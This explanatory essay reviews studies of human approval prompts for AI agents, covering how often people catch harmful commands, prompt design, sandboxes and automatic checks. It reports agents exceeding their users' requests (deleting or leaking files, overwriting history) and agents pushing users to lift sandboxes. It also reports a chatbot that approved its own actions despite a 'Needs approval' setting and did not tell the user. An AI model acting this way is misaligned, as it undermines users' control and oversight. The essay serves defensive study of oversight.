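The perfect reviewer approves commands more often than the mediocre one, and almost as often as the person who never looks at them. When harmful commands are this rare, a 97% approval rate could come from someone who judges danger very well or from someone who doesn't judge it at all.

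The example also shows why people might stop trying to judge commands. Only about one refusal in 41 prevents harm. The other 40 delay the user's own work, and the user notices each delay. A harmful command that they approve may do its damage unnoticed, so they get little feedback that would teach them to look harder.

To learn how well people judge commands, researchers need to know which commands are harmful and count how many of those people refuse.

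### Whether people catch harmful proposals

The largest such test is Anthropic's. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it.

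Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%). Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a habit forming within hours. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the researchers randomized when each tester saw that command, the later group may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start.

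There are other reasons to think that people would catch more than 13.6% of harmful commands in ordinary work. The testers were not protecting their own files, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts, and did not report how often testers refused harmless commands. But even if people caught three times as many harmful commands, they would still miss most of them.

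Two smaller studies found that people caught more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them harmful. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it had filled with the detailed invoices. The recipient was correct and the file name looked harmless, so people could spot the problem only if they knew the user's instruction and how the agent had made the file.

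In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Each prompt described the action in plain language instead of showing a command.

| Study and type of prompt | Share of proposals that were bad | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused |
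|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary command prompt | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | Half | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | About 60% | About 6% |

People were least likely to refuse a harmful proposal in the study where harmful proposals were rarest. This fits the idea that people become careless when harmful proposals are rare, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and prompts. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the idea directly by varying the proportion of harmful proposals.

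The studies also differ in what counts as a "bad" action. One of the seven unrequested actions in Yan's study was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action by hand, 30 allowed the call, and many of them may have been glad of it. Excluding it lowers the group's approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%. Still, about a third of the group let the assistant read private messages, and a third let it permanently delete an old work document. They understood what the assistant was going to do, so better knowledge of commands would not have helped.

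### Better prompts

The obvious improvement is to state in plain words what a command will do. Hossain and colleagues tested several types of prompt, with 20 people using each. People approved 55% of the harmful actions when the prompt gave only a short description, 43% when it added the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The final version connected the same facts in one statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from the detailed invoices, and people approved 24% of the harmful actions.

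Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. The final step may also have helped, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people did equally badly with the log and the statement, approving 7 of 30 harmful actions with each.

Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the fullest version. Over the 10,000 commands in the invented example, the extra 17 seconds would add up to about 47 hours. Users are unlikely to spend that much time on harmless commands like `mkdir Soups`, so detailed prompts make sense only for the few actions that could do serious harm. An explanation in a prompt can also be wrong or misleading, so users need a way to check it.

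Explaining a command in plain words also has limits, because nobody may know the command's effects until it runs. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a system that lets the agent run the command but keeps its changes separate from the user's real files. The user then sees which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and accepts or rejects the changes. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent itself noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

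This gives people something much easier to judge than a command, because "deleted 400 photographs" is plain English. It also replaces many decisions with one. But people can skim a list of changes just as they skim a prompt, and the method can't reverse everything, such as a command sending a password to a stranger. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by asking the user before a command reads sensitive files.

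Checking the source is the best defence against many ClickFix pages, but it helps much less with an AI agent's command. The prompt does come from the user's own agent, even when the agent is about to make a mistake. It is more useful to check whether the action fits the task. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% said they were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task, and 64% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests. A prompt can make this check easier by repeating the user's original instruction next to the proposed action. If the agent proposes to use their private messages, for example, the user can see that they only asked for help with a trip budget.

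The source still matters for anything the agent brings in from elsewhere. When the agent installs a program, someone has to check the download address, as with a copied installation command.

### Limits that work without anyone reading

Designers can also block whole classes of action. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, has a check designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This restores some of the effort that an approval prompt removes, which gives the user a chance to reconsider.

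Many agents block commands by comparing their text with a list of forbidden words, but such a list can miss some of the many ways to delete a file. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 52 of these, a filter had failed because it checked the command's wording and not its effect. A rule that protects the folder itself works however the command is worded.

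Michael and Roesner argue for enforcing such rules with ordinary software, which applies them the same way every time, instead of an AI model's judgement. Of the 21 proposed permission systems they reviewed, 12 enforced rules predictably. None of the 21 combined predictable enforcement with precisely defined rules and little work for the user.

It is less clear who should set the rules. Yan asked 35 people to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant asked for permission, they approved two thirds of the actions they had not requested. As a group, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who had approved or refused each action individually.

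Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should be allowed to do various things. They later saw prompts for 56 actions that they themselves had said it should never take, and they approved 24. A firm rule would have blocked all 24 approved actions. However, the few "never" rules that participants did choose also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

People may therefore need sensible blocks that are on by default and that they can deliberately lift. Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests some things to block. About 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. A default that most users already agree with would cause few complaints and would still apply when they were tired.

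Another approach is to run commands in a sandbox, a restricted area where a program can use only certain files or connections. A command pasted in a ClickFix attack normally has no such limit. If a sandbox contains only copies of ten recipes, a harmful command run inside it can destroy the copies but not the originals.

In 42% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues examined, the damage went beyond the folder the agent was working in. A sandbox around that folder might have prevented much of that outside damage, but not the damage inside the folder. The cases come from public complaints and security reports, so the percentage may not hold for agents in general.

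Sandboxes also get in the way of work. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but hard to maintain, because each new ability has to be set up and anything that requires the internet breaks the isolation. When a command fails in the sandbox, some agents ask to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like this pushed people into turning the protection off, which leaves the same tired user to judge the commands. Sandboxes help most with tasks that rarely need anything outside them.

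### Asking less often

If frequent prompts make people careless, fewer prompts should make them more careful. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) explored this with a simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. In the simulation, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The simulation assumed that repeated prompts tire people in this way, so it can't show whether they actually do.

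In Yan's small study of real people, one group was asked to approve all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked only about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. The second group approved slightly more of those seven (46% compared with 40%). The difference could easily be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the study found no sign that removing the harmless prompts made people look harder at the others.

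Suppose an automatic check in the invented example flags eight of the ten harmful commands and 40 of the harmless ones, which is close to the error rates Anthropic published in March. Only 48 commands then need attention, and one in six of them is harmful.

If the system blocks all 48, two harmful commands run. If the user reviews them instead and still catches only half of the eight harmful ones, the other four run, along with the two that the check missed. That makes six, which is worse than the five that ran when the user reviewed everything. The user would have to catch more than five of the eight to make the new arrangement better. People might manage this with so few prompts to read, but designers shouldn't assume they will.

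Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks a flagged action and has the agent look for a safer way. It goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the automatic check, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

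### The case for keeping human approval

Automatic checks also make mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested its check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the check but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

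In most of the misses, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't necessarily include permission to overwrite its history. Only the user knows for certain what they meant, or which files they would mind losing.

Approval has uses besides catching disasters. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted their agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers most wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when their instructions were unclear (57%). People can answer these questions about what they want without reading a command, and the questions arise far less often than every few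 seconds.

Approval prompts also give users some control, or at least show them that they have a choice. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action by itself even when they had chosen "Needs approval". For example, it created an email draft without asking them or telling them that it had skipped the question. An automatic decision may be the better one, but a user who doesn't know about it can't object.

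That choice has some value even when people use it imperfectly. Yan's participants who decided on every action themselves stopped most of the unrequested ones and few of the others. But they were supervising a short, clearly described day, not reviewing commands all afternoon. The evidence supports saving human approval for actions that are rare, serious and easy to describe, and backing it with blocks, limited access and automatic checks for when the person clicks "allow" without looking.
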